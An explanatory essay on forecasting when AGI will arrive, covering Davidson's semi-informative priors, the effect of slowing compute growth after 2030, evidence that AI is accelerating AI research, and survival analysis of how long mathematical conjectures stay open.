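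That last figure gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year in the 1990s. If each year is instead weighted by its technological progress, which Davidson measures by growth in French GDP per person, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 amounts to only 139 modern years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises to 3.1%.

### Where 1/300 comes from

The first-trial probability matters far more. With the other inputs at their central values, 1/50 gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, 1/100 gives 8.9%, 1/1,000 gives 1.5%, and 1/3,000 gives 0.5%.

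Nobody can look up how often a project like AGI succeeds in its first year, so Davidson works backward from longer periods. With one virtual success, the chance of success within the first n years is n/(N − 1 + n). If a forecaster thinks a field like AI has a 25% chance of reaching its goal within a century, then 100/(N + 99) = 0.25, and N is 301. To judge what such a chance should be, Davidson uses four reference classes:

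| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; about 1/300 on a cautious view, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| High-impact technology that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly |
| Technology that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
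| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The first class is based on 11 technical and scientific successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, the cautious estimate is only a 25% chance of success within 100 years. The third class gives an upper limit on AGI's annual probability, because the arrival of AGI in a given year must be less likely than the arrival of some transformative technology. Davidson counts two such transformations in history.

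Davidson uses the second class to cap the first-trial probability. A reader commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same prior should work for other technologies in these classes, such as mind reading or medicine that extends life faster than people age. If they all got a high first-trial probability, we would have to expect many transformative inventions each decade, which the cap avoids. Davidson adds that wilder goals call for different inputs. Turning lead into gold, for instance, would need a much earlier start date and a higher probability that it is impossible.

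Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three in either direction. Reviewers suggested other reference classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the moon. The choice of reference class can therefore change the forecast more than decades of failure do.

### Counting research and computing instead of years

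A calendar year counts as one trial however many people work on AI that year. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. Percentages suit a forecaster who doesn't know even roughly how much effort AGI needs. If each researcher-year were a trial, exponential growth in the field would concentrate most of the probability in a couple of decades.

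A standard economic model of research supports the choice. Let A be the level of AI technology and L the number of researchers, and suppose that A rises at the rate

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

where δ is a constant and φ measures how far past progress makes new progress easier. Evidence from other fields suggests that φ is below 1. In that case A is proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is the total of researcher-years so far, and every 1% increase in R raises A by the same percentage. With φ = 1/2, for example, it raises A by about 2%. Davidson then assumes that each such step in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

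The first-trial probability of 1/300 was meant for a typical field, and Davidson takes typical growth to be 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. The number of published papers suggests that AI research grew by about 11% a year. At that rate, one year of AI research adds as many 1% steps as about 2.5 years in a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 159 ordinary years, and the next 16 as about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. Faster growth increases the number of past failures as well as future opportunities, but its net effect is to raise the probability.

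If growth has stayed at 11%, six more years without AGI have lowered the chance over a 16-year period from 8.0% to 7.7%.

For the third definition, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing that anyone has used to develop an AI system. This definition requires a way to convert research into an equivalent amount of computing. OpenAI found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about 5.5 halvings, and total AI research roughly doubled in the same period, so Davidson treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing.

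The count starts with $1 of computing in 1956 and ends with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for about $4.6 million. Davidson assumed that computing would become a hundred times cheaper by 2036. He estimated that the chance of AGI by then was 7% if the largest training run cost $100 million and 13% if it cost $100 billion.

Davidson also tried two biological yardsticks. The first gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run uses 10^24 operations, roughly what a brain performs by the age of 30. The second sets the 50% point at 10^41 operations, the estimate for all of animal evolution, and starts counting failures at 10^21. Although the second sets the computing requirement far higher, it gives a higher chance of AGI by 2036, about 17% against 12%, because AI developers had only recently passed 10^21 operations and there were few failures to count. Averaging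 these methods with the evenly spread list of computing amounts from the desk comparison gives 15%.

Davidson's summary of the chance of AGI by 2036 compares the three definitions:

| Trial definition | Low first-trial probability, cautious growth forecasts | Central | High first-trial probability, fast growth | High, with a late start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
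| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

### Weighting the rules

Davidson's central estimate combines the three definitions, starting with 30% on each and 10% on AGI being impossible. As with the easy, hard and impossible hypotheses, each then gains or loses weight according to how likely it made the absence of AGI by 2020.

The calendar-year rule had given an 82% chance that AGI would not yet have arrived, the researcher-year rule 65%, and the computing rules between about 51% and 89%. Updating with Davidson's inputs raises the weight on the calendar-year rule from 30% to 33% and the weight on AGI being impossible from 10% to 13%. The weight on the researcher-year rule falls to 26%, and the combined weight on the computing rules falls to 28%. With these weights, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 7.5%, which Davidson rounds to 8%. Leaving the weights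 unchanged would have made it about 0.2 percentage points higher.

The change is larger when the mixture includes a rule with a very high first-trial probability. Suppose a forecaster divides her weight equally among calendar-year rules with first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. With fixed weights, she would give AGI a 9.5% chance by 2036. Updating the weights cuts the 1/10 rule's weight from a third to 7% and lowers her forecast to 5.4%.

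A forecaster can't consistently keep her weights on different theories fixed while an event keeps not happening. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a button has a 50% chance of making a sound on each press and that it never makes one. If she ignores the evidence from silent presses, she gives each new press a 25% chance of making a sound, which implies a 58% chance of a sound within three presses. That is higher than the 50% chance she gave to the button working at all.

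| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on late start dates | None | 15% | 80% |
| Weight on calendar-year rule | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-year rule | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing rules | 0 | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on impossibility | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

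Davidson set the weights by intuition and regards the outer columns as quite extreme, since each combines several cautious or several bold choices.

### Can failure alone justify a low forecast?

Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence that it is unlikely to arrive by 2036. A forecaster who puts the chance much below 5% must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

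The calendar-year rule supports this. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of success within 16 years was 5.1% at the start in 1956 and 4.2% after 64 failures. With 1/1,000, it fell only from 1.6% to 1.5%, so a forecaster could have reached nearly the 2020 figure in 1956. Someone who started with a very optimistic 1/10 would still have been at 18% in 2020.

But other inputs lead to a different result. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 and only 0.1 virtual successes, the same 64 failures cut the 16-year chance from 9.4% to 2.0%. Under Laplace's rule with a 20% weight on impossibility, the chance falls from 75% to about 1%. In both cases, the forecaster initially thought AGI would probably be either quite easy or extremely hard or impossible, and decades of failure have nearly ruled out its being easy.

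Davidson seems to have good reasons to reject both sets of inputs, since one requires a huge update from unsurprising failures and the other requires a 50% chance of success in the first year. The conclusion is therefore right for anyone who expected a long project but wasn't sure how long. Anyone who shared the highest hopes of the 1950s should have updated much more in response to the failures.

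### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

The history of the electric light shows why the idea of a first trial can seem meaningless. In the late 1870s Thomas Edison's team tested one filament material after another, which does look like a series of trials, each with some modest chance of success. But Humphry Davy had produced electric light at the start of the century, and other inventors had patented bulbs some forty years before Edison. The earliest attempts had practically no chance of producing a cheap, lasting bulb, because the inventors lacked the necessary materials and knowledge. So it's hard to say which attempt was the first trial, or why its chance of success should have any bearing on Edison's.

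Davidson replies that the framework doesn't need trials to be real, because we can read it directly as a distribution over the total wait. The central calendar-year rule gives AGI a 25% chance within 100 years of work and a 50% chance within 299, and a forecaster can decide whether she believes those figures without thinking about 1957. This deals with the question of meaning, but the distribution still has the awkward feature of putting more probability on 1957 than on any later year.

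One remedy is a later start date, such as 1966. A better one is to assume that AGI requires several separate achievements. If there are two independent tasks, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance that researchers have finished both within n years is (n/(99 + n))². This is 1 in 10,000 for the first year and about 25% for the first century. The one-task rule gives about the same chance over the century but puts more of it in the earliest years. Given no AGI by 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4% with two tasks, a little above the one-task figure of 4.2%, and 6.9% with 100 tasks.

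Davidson also simulated steps that researchers must complete in order. With ten steps, the yearly chance stays below that of the one-step rule for about 50 years and then passes it. By then the two differ by less than a factor of two.

The forecasts stay close because the isolated forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain, and it could be only one. If she learned that several independent tasks were still unsolved after 64 years of work on each, her forecast would fall steeply. Applying Laplace's rule to each task gives a 20% chance of solving all the remaining tasks by 2036 if one is left, 4% if two are left and 0.8% if three are left. Independence is a strong assumption, because it means that solving 997 of 1,000 tasks would give her no reason to think the last three were easy.

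One academic reviewer of the framework thought it paid too little attention to such changes over time. Each breakthrough would require new inputs, and a government hostile to AI or a war over it could change the chance of success in any year. These are fair criticisms of a forecast that runs to 2100.

### Reviews and later evidence

The same reviewer objected to summing up so much ignorance in a single probability. A coin we know is fair and a coin we know nothing about both get 50%, but we might want to act differently on them. Suppose preparing for AGI has a value of 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, while doing nothing has a value of 1 either way. If AGI is far in four of five equally weighted forecasts and near in one, preparing has an expected value of 0.6, so a forecaster who maximizes expected value does nothing. A forecaster who minimizes her worst regret prepares, because she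 could lose 2 by doing nothing but only 1 by preparing. Averaging the rules into 8% discards the disagreement between them, which the second forecaster needs to make her choice.

Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, contrasted mathematical papers that state their assumptions at the start with papers that scatter key assumptions throughout. The 8% estimate depends on the 25% chance of success in a century, the exchange rate between research and computing, spending forecasts for 2036 and a set of intuitive weights, and readers who want to check it have to dig for these.

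Davidson also names several weaknesses in the framework. It can't represent confidence that AGI will arrive by some deadline, and its inputs hardly respond to small changes in the definition of AGI. The most serious weakness is that it doesn't account for what AI can do. In 2021 Davidson expected this to make the near-term forecasts too high, because AI systems were still far from matching people at tasks such as running a company or doing scientific research. To correct for this, Davidson suggested ruling out the years before 2026, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

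Those years have now passed without AGI, so the central estimate is now roughly 4.6%. But it leaves out evidence that now favors earlier arrival. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, a level Davidson's central estimate reaches only in 2100. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can automate all white-collar work far sooner than 2100. Both sources' definitions differ from Davidson's, but not by enough to explain the gap.

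Davidson noted in 2021 that expert surveys and Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast both gave higher chances of AGI than his priors did, and advised readers who trusted them to raise their forecasts. In the discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one participant recalls that Cotra's report implied a median wait of about 30 years, semi-informative priors a much longer one, and a later model of AI progress driven by computing power a much shorter one. Coefficient Giving, which published Davidson's work when it was called Open Philanthropy, now heads it with a note that some of the content may be out of date.

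## When growing effort makes the next year more likely

A calendar year is a poor unit for a trial when people work much harder in some years than in others. Suppose AGI needs some fixed but unknown amount of computing power. Developers who quadruple their computing in a year test two doublings, compared with one if they double it and none if they add nothing. Davidson's computing-based trials raised the forecast for 2036 because growth was fast. By the same reasoning, the yearly chance should fall when growth slows.

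### A build-up that slows in 2030

We can measure progress by effective computing, meaning the computing used to train the largest AI system multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. The yearly chance of AGI is then roughly

(chance of success per tenfold increase, given none so far) × (tenfold increases per year)

The first factor depends on what the forecaster believes about how much computing AGI needs, and the second on how fast developers are scaling up.

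Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives each of the next ten tenfold increases in effective computing an 8% chance of being the one that produces AGI. The remaining 20% covers the possibilities that AGI needs more computing than that or never arrives. Suppose also that effective computing grows tenfold a year until the end of 2030 and about 1.8-fold a year after that, so that each further tenfold increase takes four years.

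| Year | Tenfold increases in the year | Probability remaining at the start | Chance of AGI in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 100% | 8.0% |
| 2028 | 1 | 92% | 8.7% |
| 2029 | 1 | 84% | 9.5% |
| 2030 | 1 | 76% | 10.5% |
| 2031 | 1/4 | 68% | 2.9% |
| 2035 | 1/4 | 60% | 3.3% |
| 2040 | 1/4 | 50% | 4.0% |

While growth is steady, the chance rises slowly, as it did for the next drawer in the desk problem. The chance drops in 2031 only because growth slows. If growth had stayed at tenfold a year, the chance that year would have been 11.8%.

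This forecaster gives AGI a 32% chance of arriving in the four years to the end of 2030. If it hasn't arrived by then, she gives it only a 29% chance over the next ten years, and her median date moves from the end of 2039 to the end of 2047. With a gentler slowdown, the yearly chance would fall gradually instead of abruptly. For example, if growth eases in steps from one order of magnitude in 2030 to a quarter of one in 2034, the yearly chance falls from 10.5% to 3.7% over that period.

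In this example, developers use more computing in 2031 than ever before, but AGI is less likely to arrive that year than in 2027 because the example treats AGI as a threshold. Repeating last year's training run at the same size therefore teaches a developer nothing new. In oil drilling, by contrast, each well is a fresh chance, so a company that keeps drilling at a high but constant rate keeps a high hazard. AI research is partly like drilling, since researchers can try new ideas on the same machines.

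Epoch AI's interactive forecasting model uses the threshold principle. It combines an estimate of the computing power that transformative AI would need with projections of investment, algorithmic progress and the supply of computing power. From these it calculates the probability that developers will meet the requirement by each future year. With its default settings, the model gives a high chance of transformative AI by 2050.

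### By 2030 or much later

In 2025 Benjamin Todd used this kind of reasoning to argue that AGI will either arrive by about 2030 or probably take much longer. Computing for the largest training runs had been growing more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms made each unit of computing go about three times further each year. Todd expected both to run into limits between about 2028 and 2032:

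- Money: a $10 billion training run looked affordable by 2028, but the next tenfold increase would need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, comparable to the Apollo program.
- Electricity: AI chips were on course to use about 4% of American electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take 40%.
- Chips: TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, could comfortably produce five times as many, but fifty times as many would be a huge challenge.
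- Researchers: OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees to 3,000 in four years, and no field can keep multiplying its workforce like that for long.

If computing and algorithmic efficiency each grew by 50% a year instead of tripling, progress that now takes one year would take 2.7 years. Todd gave roughly even odds to transformative AI arriving by around 2030, though the figure could be anywhere from 30% to 80% "depending on the day".

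Dwarkesh Patel made the same argument more bluntly in a June post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), writing that AGI would come "this decade or bust", then immediately qualifying this to a lower probability per year after 2030. By then, Patel argued, growth in training compute would have to end for lack of chips, power and even GDP, and researchers would already have found the easier algorithmic improvements. Patel also gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does. This estimate is compatible with a lower yearly probability after 2030, because half the probability can fall in the first seven years while the other half is spread thinly over several decades.

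### Spending and computing since then

Spending on AI has grown faster than many people thought possible. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Revenue has helped to pay for it. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annualized rate of 8 times in the first part of 2026. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth.

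Simple arithmetic still supports Todd and Patel. If Anthropic's $40 billion a year quadrupled annually for four more years, it would reach about $10 trillion, roughly a third of what the American economy produces. Electricity sets a similar limit. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) cites a projection that American AI data centers will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 by 2030. Growth at the same pace would require 500 gigawatts by 2035, more electricity than all American customers buy today.

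Growth may already be easing. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, reports that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. For the most recent year, Jason Li puts the factor at 2.6 in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. That is about a fifth slower on a logarithmic scale, although the two estimates may not count chips in the same way. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate.

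Two other sources of growth are close to their limits. Longer training runs account for about a third of the increase in training computing since 2018, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027. Training text is also running short. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that one of 2026's largest models might need 400 trillion tokens (fragments of words) to be trained most efficiently, while a standard archive of the web held about 240 trillion before 2023. Developers can partly make up for the shortage by training on the same text several times.

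These limits will probably slow growth gradually rather than suddenly. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that each further tenfold increase in computing lengthens the time between starting a project and using it, and that investors will want returns before they commit to the next increase. The funding limit Todd described now looks looser than it did in 2025, but limits on power and chips still make it hard to see how computing could keep growing at its recent pace far into the 2030s.

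### Whether software can keep the chance high

A slowdown in computing lowers the yearly chance of AGI only as far as algorithms don't make up for it. In the example, suppose that 0.6 of each year's tenfold step comes from computing and 0.4 from algorithms, and that after 2030 they supply 0.1 and 0.15. The chance for 2031 depends heavily on what happens to the second number:

| After 2030 | Tenfold increases in 2031 | Chance of AGI in 2031 |
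|---|---|---|
| Computing and algorithms both slow | 0.25 | 2.9% |
| Only computing slows | 0.5 | 5.9% |
| Computing slows, algorithms go twice as fast | 0.9 | 10.6% |

In the last row, the drop after 2030 disappears.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a reason to expect the first row. Researchers need computing to test their ideas, so a slowdown in computing also slows algorithms. Their model is close to the one Davidson used for research, but A is now algorithmic efficiency, and the computing spent on experiments, E, replaces the number of researchers:

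dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

where λ measures how much experiments help and a larger β means that good ideas run out faster. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If growth in computing halves, so does growth in algorithmic efficiency, and so does growth in METR's time horizon for AI agents. Using OpenAI's own projections, in which growth in computing slows from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues find that agents would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033. The simple trend gives 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

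Whitfill and colleagues tested one prediction of their model on two families of AI models, each trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of computing. Time horizons rose with computing at similar rates in both families, though the curve flattened somewhat for the largest models. This modestly supports the model but doesn't test the assumption that matters most here, that only computing limits research. That assumption rules out the possibility that AI researchers could speed up research.

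A co-writer of the *AI 2027* scenario argued in a reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast page that once AI can program better than any person, algorithmic progress will accelerate so much that an advance Patel expects in 2032 could come years sooner.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence that this has begun. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic's score on an index of many benchmarks has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies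 are included, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, according to Globaia. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward in three steps:

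1. Training computing has not sped up, so algorithmic progress must be going two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. If labor and experimental computing matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labor. Labor must therefore have risen four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, which brings the figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. If the gains compound, progress could become extremely fast. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, less than a year away.

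Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of this is due to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* computing didn't explain the speed-up, but a company whose researchers work faster will also buy more computing for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45, so doubling experimental computing alone raises the pace by 37%. Accounting for the growth in experimental computing cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. If that is right, much of the speed-up depends on the same growth in computing that Todd and Patel expect to slow.

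Google DeepMind's experience has been more mixed. *Gemini 4 Argon*, an October 2026 safety report on one of Google's models, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but found that some components of the work were becoming automated while humans remained involved. Both can be true if the work people still do, or the wait for experiments, limits the overall pace. According to an essay published by Epoch AI in defense of multi-decade forecasts, experimental computing and real-world data are likely to remain bottlenecks of this kind.

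METR's findings are good evidence for a higher chance of AGI in the next few years. They are weaker evidence about the years after 2030, because a forecaster who reaches 2031 without AGI will have reason to lower her estimate of the feedback from AI to AI research. Suppose she now gives even odds that this feedback is strong enough to double the pace to two tenfold steps a year. On the example's numbers, AGI has a 64% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 with strong feedback and a 32% chance without it. If four years pass without AGI, her probability of strong feedback falls from 50% to 35%.

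So I think Todd and Patel are right that if AGI hasn't arrived by the mid-2030s, the chance of it arriving in any given year will probably be lower than it is now. But Patel's word "craters" seems too strong, because it is still unclear how far AI labor can replace growth in computing.

### Milestones reached while the event is absent

Elapsed time shows only that the event hasn't happened. A forecaster who can see the research also learns which intermediate steps researchers have completed, and that can raise the hazard even though the event still hasn't happened.

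Suppose AGI can't arrive until agents can reliably carry out month-long projects. That milestone has a constant hazard of 10% a year, and once researchers reach it, AGI has a hazard of 10% a year too. Ten years go by without AGI. A forecaster who has heard nothing else should think it equally likely that researchers have and haven't reached the milestone, so her hazard rate for AGI is 5% a year. Someone who has watched the field knows which is the case:

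| | Hazard rate now | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that AGI hasn't arrived | 5% | 45% |
| Knows the milestone hasn't been reached | 0 | 26% |
| Knows the milestone has been reached | 10% | 63% |

The well-informed forecasters are still consistent with the uninformed one, since the average of 26% and 63% is 45%.

Recent AI progress has included a lot of such news. Epoch AI finds that after April 2024, the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast as in the two years before. This acceleration should raise a forecaster's probability of AGI only if the index measures steps that AGI requires and the forecaster hadn't already expected the acceleration.

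The absence of a milestone can also be a reason to lower the forecast for the next year. Patel expects AI companies to release a flawed early version of on-the-job learning well before one that works as well as a person's. On that view, AGI is unlikely to arrive in a year that begins without even a flawed version, and the release of one would be a reason to raise the forecast sharply.

### Years lost to a pause, a war or a funding collapse

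Suppose a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply of chips, and effective computing stays flat from the start of 2027 to the end of 2029. Developers test no new amounts of computing in those three years, so nobody learns anything about how hard AGI is. The next tenfold increase therefore still has an 8% chance of producing AGI, as it did at the end of 2026.

A forecaster who counts calendar years would wrongly record the three years when work stopped as failures. Under the time-invariant rule, with a count that starts in 2012, the chance of AGI in the next ten years was 42% at the end of 2026. Counting those three years would lower it to 37%. If she leaves them out, the chance is still 42% for the ten years after work resumes.

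Her forecasts for fixed dates should still fall, because less time remains for useful work. With the interruption, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 drops from 32% to 8%. If she gives the interruption a 25% chance in advance, her forecast for the end of 2030 should be 0.75 × 32% + 0.25 × 8%, or 26%.

Many interruptions are partial. A pause on large training runs might leave researchers free to improve algorithms, which in the example supply 0.4 of each tenfold step, so each year of the pause would count as 0.4 of an ordinary year. If chip makers also kept producing chips, developers might cross several tenfold steps in the first year after the pause, making the chance of AGI in that year unusually high.

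A collapse in funding needs more care, because disappointing results may have caused it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill criticized the achievements of AI research in a report to Britain's Science Research Council, and Britain then cut most of its funding for the field. The failures before the report were evidence that the problem was hard. Britain's quiet years afterward were mostly a consequence of those failures, so a forecaster who counts those years as further failures counts the same evidence twice.

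## Tests on how long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematical conjectures are well suited to testing whether the chance of success in the coming year falls as a problem gets older, as most elapsed-time priors imply. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, but there are hundreds of conjectures that were stated in a known year, and many were later proved or disproved in a known year. Mathematicians also seldom argue for long about whether a conjecture is still open, whereas people often argue at length about whether a technology has arrived.

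### A half-life of 117 years

In 2014 the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, along with the years they were proposed and settled. It checked the list again in 2020. Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, reports that the share of conjectures still open falls exponentially with age, with a half-life of 117 years.

Leaving open conjectures out of this curve would make mathematics look too fast, since the slowest problems are the most likely to be open. Treating an open conjecture's present age as its final wait would also be wrong. AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which is common in medical research, where some patients are still alive when a study ends. An open conjecture counts among the problems "at risk" up to its present age and then drops out of the calculation. At each age where somebody solved a conjecture,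 the estimator multiplies the survival function by the share of at-risk problems that stayed open at that age.

In a hypothetical set of five conjectures, mathematicians solved one after 10 years and another after 50, and the other three are still open after 30, 80 and 120 years.

- At age 10, one of the five falls, so the survival function drops to 4/5, or 80%.
- At age 30, the youngest open conjecture drops out. The survival function stays at 80%, but only three conjectures are now at risk.
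- At age 50, one of those three falls, and the survival function drops to 80% × 2/3, or 53%.

It stays at 53% from then on, because nobody has solved a conjecture that had been open longer. If we had ignored the open conjectures, we would have concluded that every conjecture is solved within 50 years.

The method assumes that the 30-year-old conjecture will have the same prospects at 50 as the older ones had at that age. If mathematicians have become more numerous or better equipped since then, its prospects are better.

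Bergal left the last point, at 750 years, out of the fit. The survival function reaches zero there, which an exponential curve never does. Bergal also warns that the last hundred years of the curve contain few data points.

### A constant chance or a falling one

A half-life of 117 years means a problem has about a 0.59% chance of being solved each year, or 1 in 169, whatever its age. This matches the first-trial probability of about 1/170 that Davidson gave for notable conjectures. Under Laplace's rule, a problem that has been open for n years has a chance of 1/(n + 2), which is much higher for young problems than for old ones.

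| Age of the open problem | Next year, half-life of 117 years | Next year, Laplace | Next ten years, half-life of 117 years | Next ten years, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.6% | 14% | 5.8% | 63% |
| 20 years | 0.6% | 4.5% | 5.8% | 32% |
| 50 years | 0.6% | 1.9% | 5.8% | 16% |
| 100 years | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 9.0% |
| 167 years | 0.6% | 0.6% | 5.8% | 5.6% |
| 300 years | 0.6% | 0.3% | 5.8% | 3.2% |

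The two models differ most for young problems. Laplace's rule predicts that 59% of conjectures still open at age 20 will be resolved before age 50, while the exponential curve predicts 16%. If the AI Impacts sample is representative, the 59% figure is far too high.

The two approaches also conflict for old conjectures. Lipton and Regan (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, compared a constant 1% chance of resolution each year with Gott's reasoning, under which a conjecture has a 75% chance of lasting at least another third of its present age. Once a conjecture is 87 years old, the constant rate gives it less than a 75% chance of lasting that long, and the gap widens with age. A 300-year-old conjecture has a 67% chance of lasting another 150 years under Gott's formula and a 22% chance under the constant rate.

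Lipton and Regan conclude that at least one of the two must be wrong, and note that data support the constant rate. But they also mention the honeycomb conjecture, that hexagons divide a surface into equal areas with the least total perimeter. A Roman author recorded it by 36 BCE, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1999. At a constant rate of 1% a year, a conjecture would have about one chance in 800 million of staying open that long. Either some problems are much harder than others, so the effective hazard should fall with age, or hardly anyone worked on the honeycomb conjecture for most of those two thousand years, so calendar years are the wrong unit.

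Ord's result for exponentially growing hazards implies that steady growth in the number of mathematicians could offset the fall in the effective hazard and keep it constant. The data would then still fit an exponential, so a problem's age could be evidence of its difficulty even if the historical rate is flat.

A milder decline in the yearly chance of a solution would also be hard to detect. Davidson's rule with a first-trial probability of 1/170 and one virtual success gives a 20-year-old problem a 0.53% chance of being solved in the next year and a 167-year-old problem a 0.30% chance. Under this rule, 63% of conjectures would still be open after a century, compared with 55% under the exponential curve, and that difference could easily go undetected in a sample of one or two hundred conjectures. The data are evidence against the high chances of a solution that Laplace's rule gives in the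 early years.

### P versus NP by 2024

The best-known forecast of this kind concerned P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In the Christmas 2010 issue of New Scientist, Arbesman and Courtland gave a roughly 50% chance that someone would settle it by 2024. They based this estimate on the distribution of times mathematicians had taken to solve 18 famous problems.

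Readers immediately objected that all 18 problems had already been solved. A letter to the magazine added that using a single distribution for the whole period assumes that mathematics progresses at a steady pace, although there are now far more mathematicians, and they have computers.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, repeated the exercise with 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, of which 60 were solved and 84 open. They found that the number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, tripling every 55 years, roughly in step with world population. This growth distorts any list of solved problems. Most conjectures are young, and a young conjecture can't yet have taken 200 years to prove. If the true waits have density f(τ), the waits of the solved conjectures have a density proportional to

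f(τ) × e^(−0.02τ)

Because mathematics has grown, conjectures that took 200 years to prove are under-represented on the solved list by a factor of e^3, or about 20, relative to those that took 50. The distribution of solving times on the list therefore has a tail that falls off at least exponentially, even if the true distribution is a Pareto with a very long tail, which the Lindy effect depends on.

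The Kaplan–Meier estimator handles this problem because it counts young open conjectures only up to their present age. It can't correct for conjectures missing from the list, and Hisano and Sornette found signs that many are. The list had too few waits of between a few years and a few decades, compared with the number of very long waits. They removed every wait shorter than 20 years and simulated the growth of mathematics with four families of distribution, including the exponential and the lognormal. None fitted significantly better than the rest. They chose an exponential with a rate of 1% a year because it was the simplest, and called the data too scarce and too unsteady for a meaningful conclusion. Their half-life is 69 years and Bergal's is 117, so even the rate is uncertain by almost a factor of two.

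They nevertheless gave P versus NP a 41% chance of being solved by 2024, and called the magazine's 50% rather optimistic but of the right order. They attribute the 41% to the 1% rate combined with growth in the number of mathematicians. But a constant 1% a year gives the same figure, 1 − e^(−0.53), over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated the problem precisely. That would have been a sensible forecast in 1971. By 2012 the problem had already been open for 41 of those years, and conditioning on this leaves only an 11% chance of a solution in the other twelve. Letting the rate grow by 2% a year from 2012 raises that to 13%.

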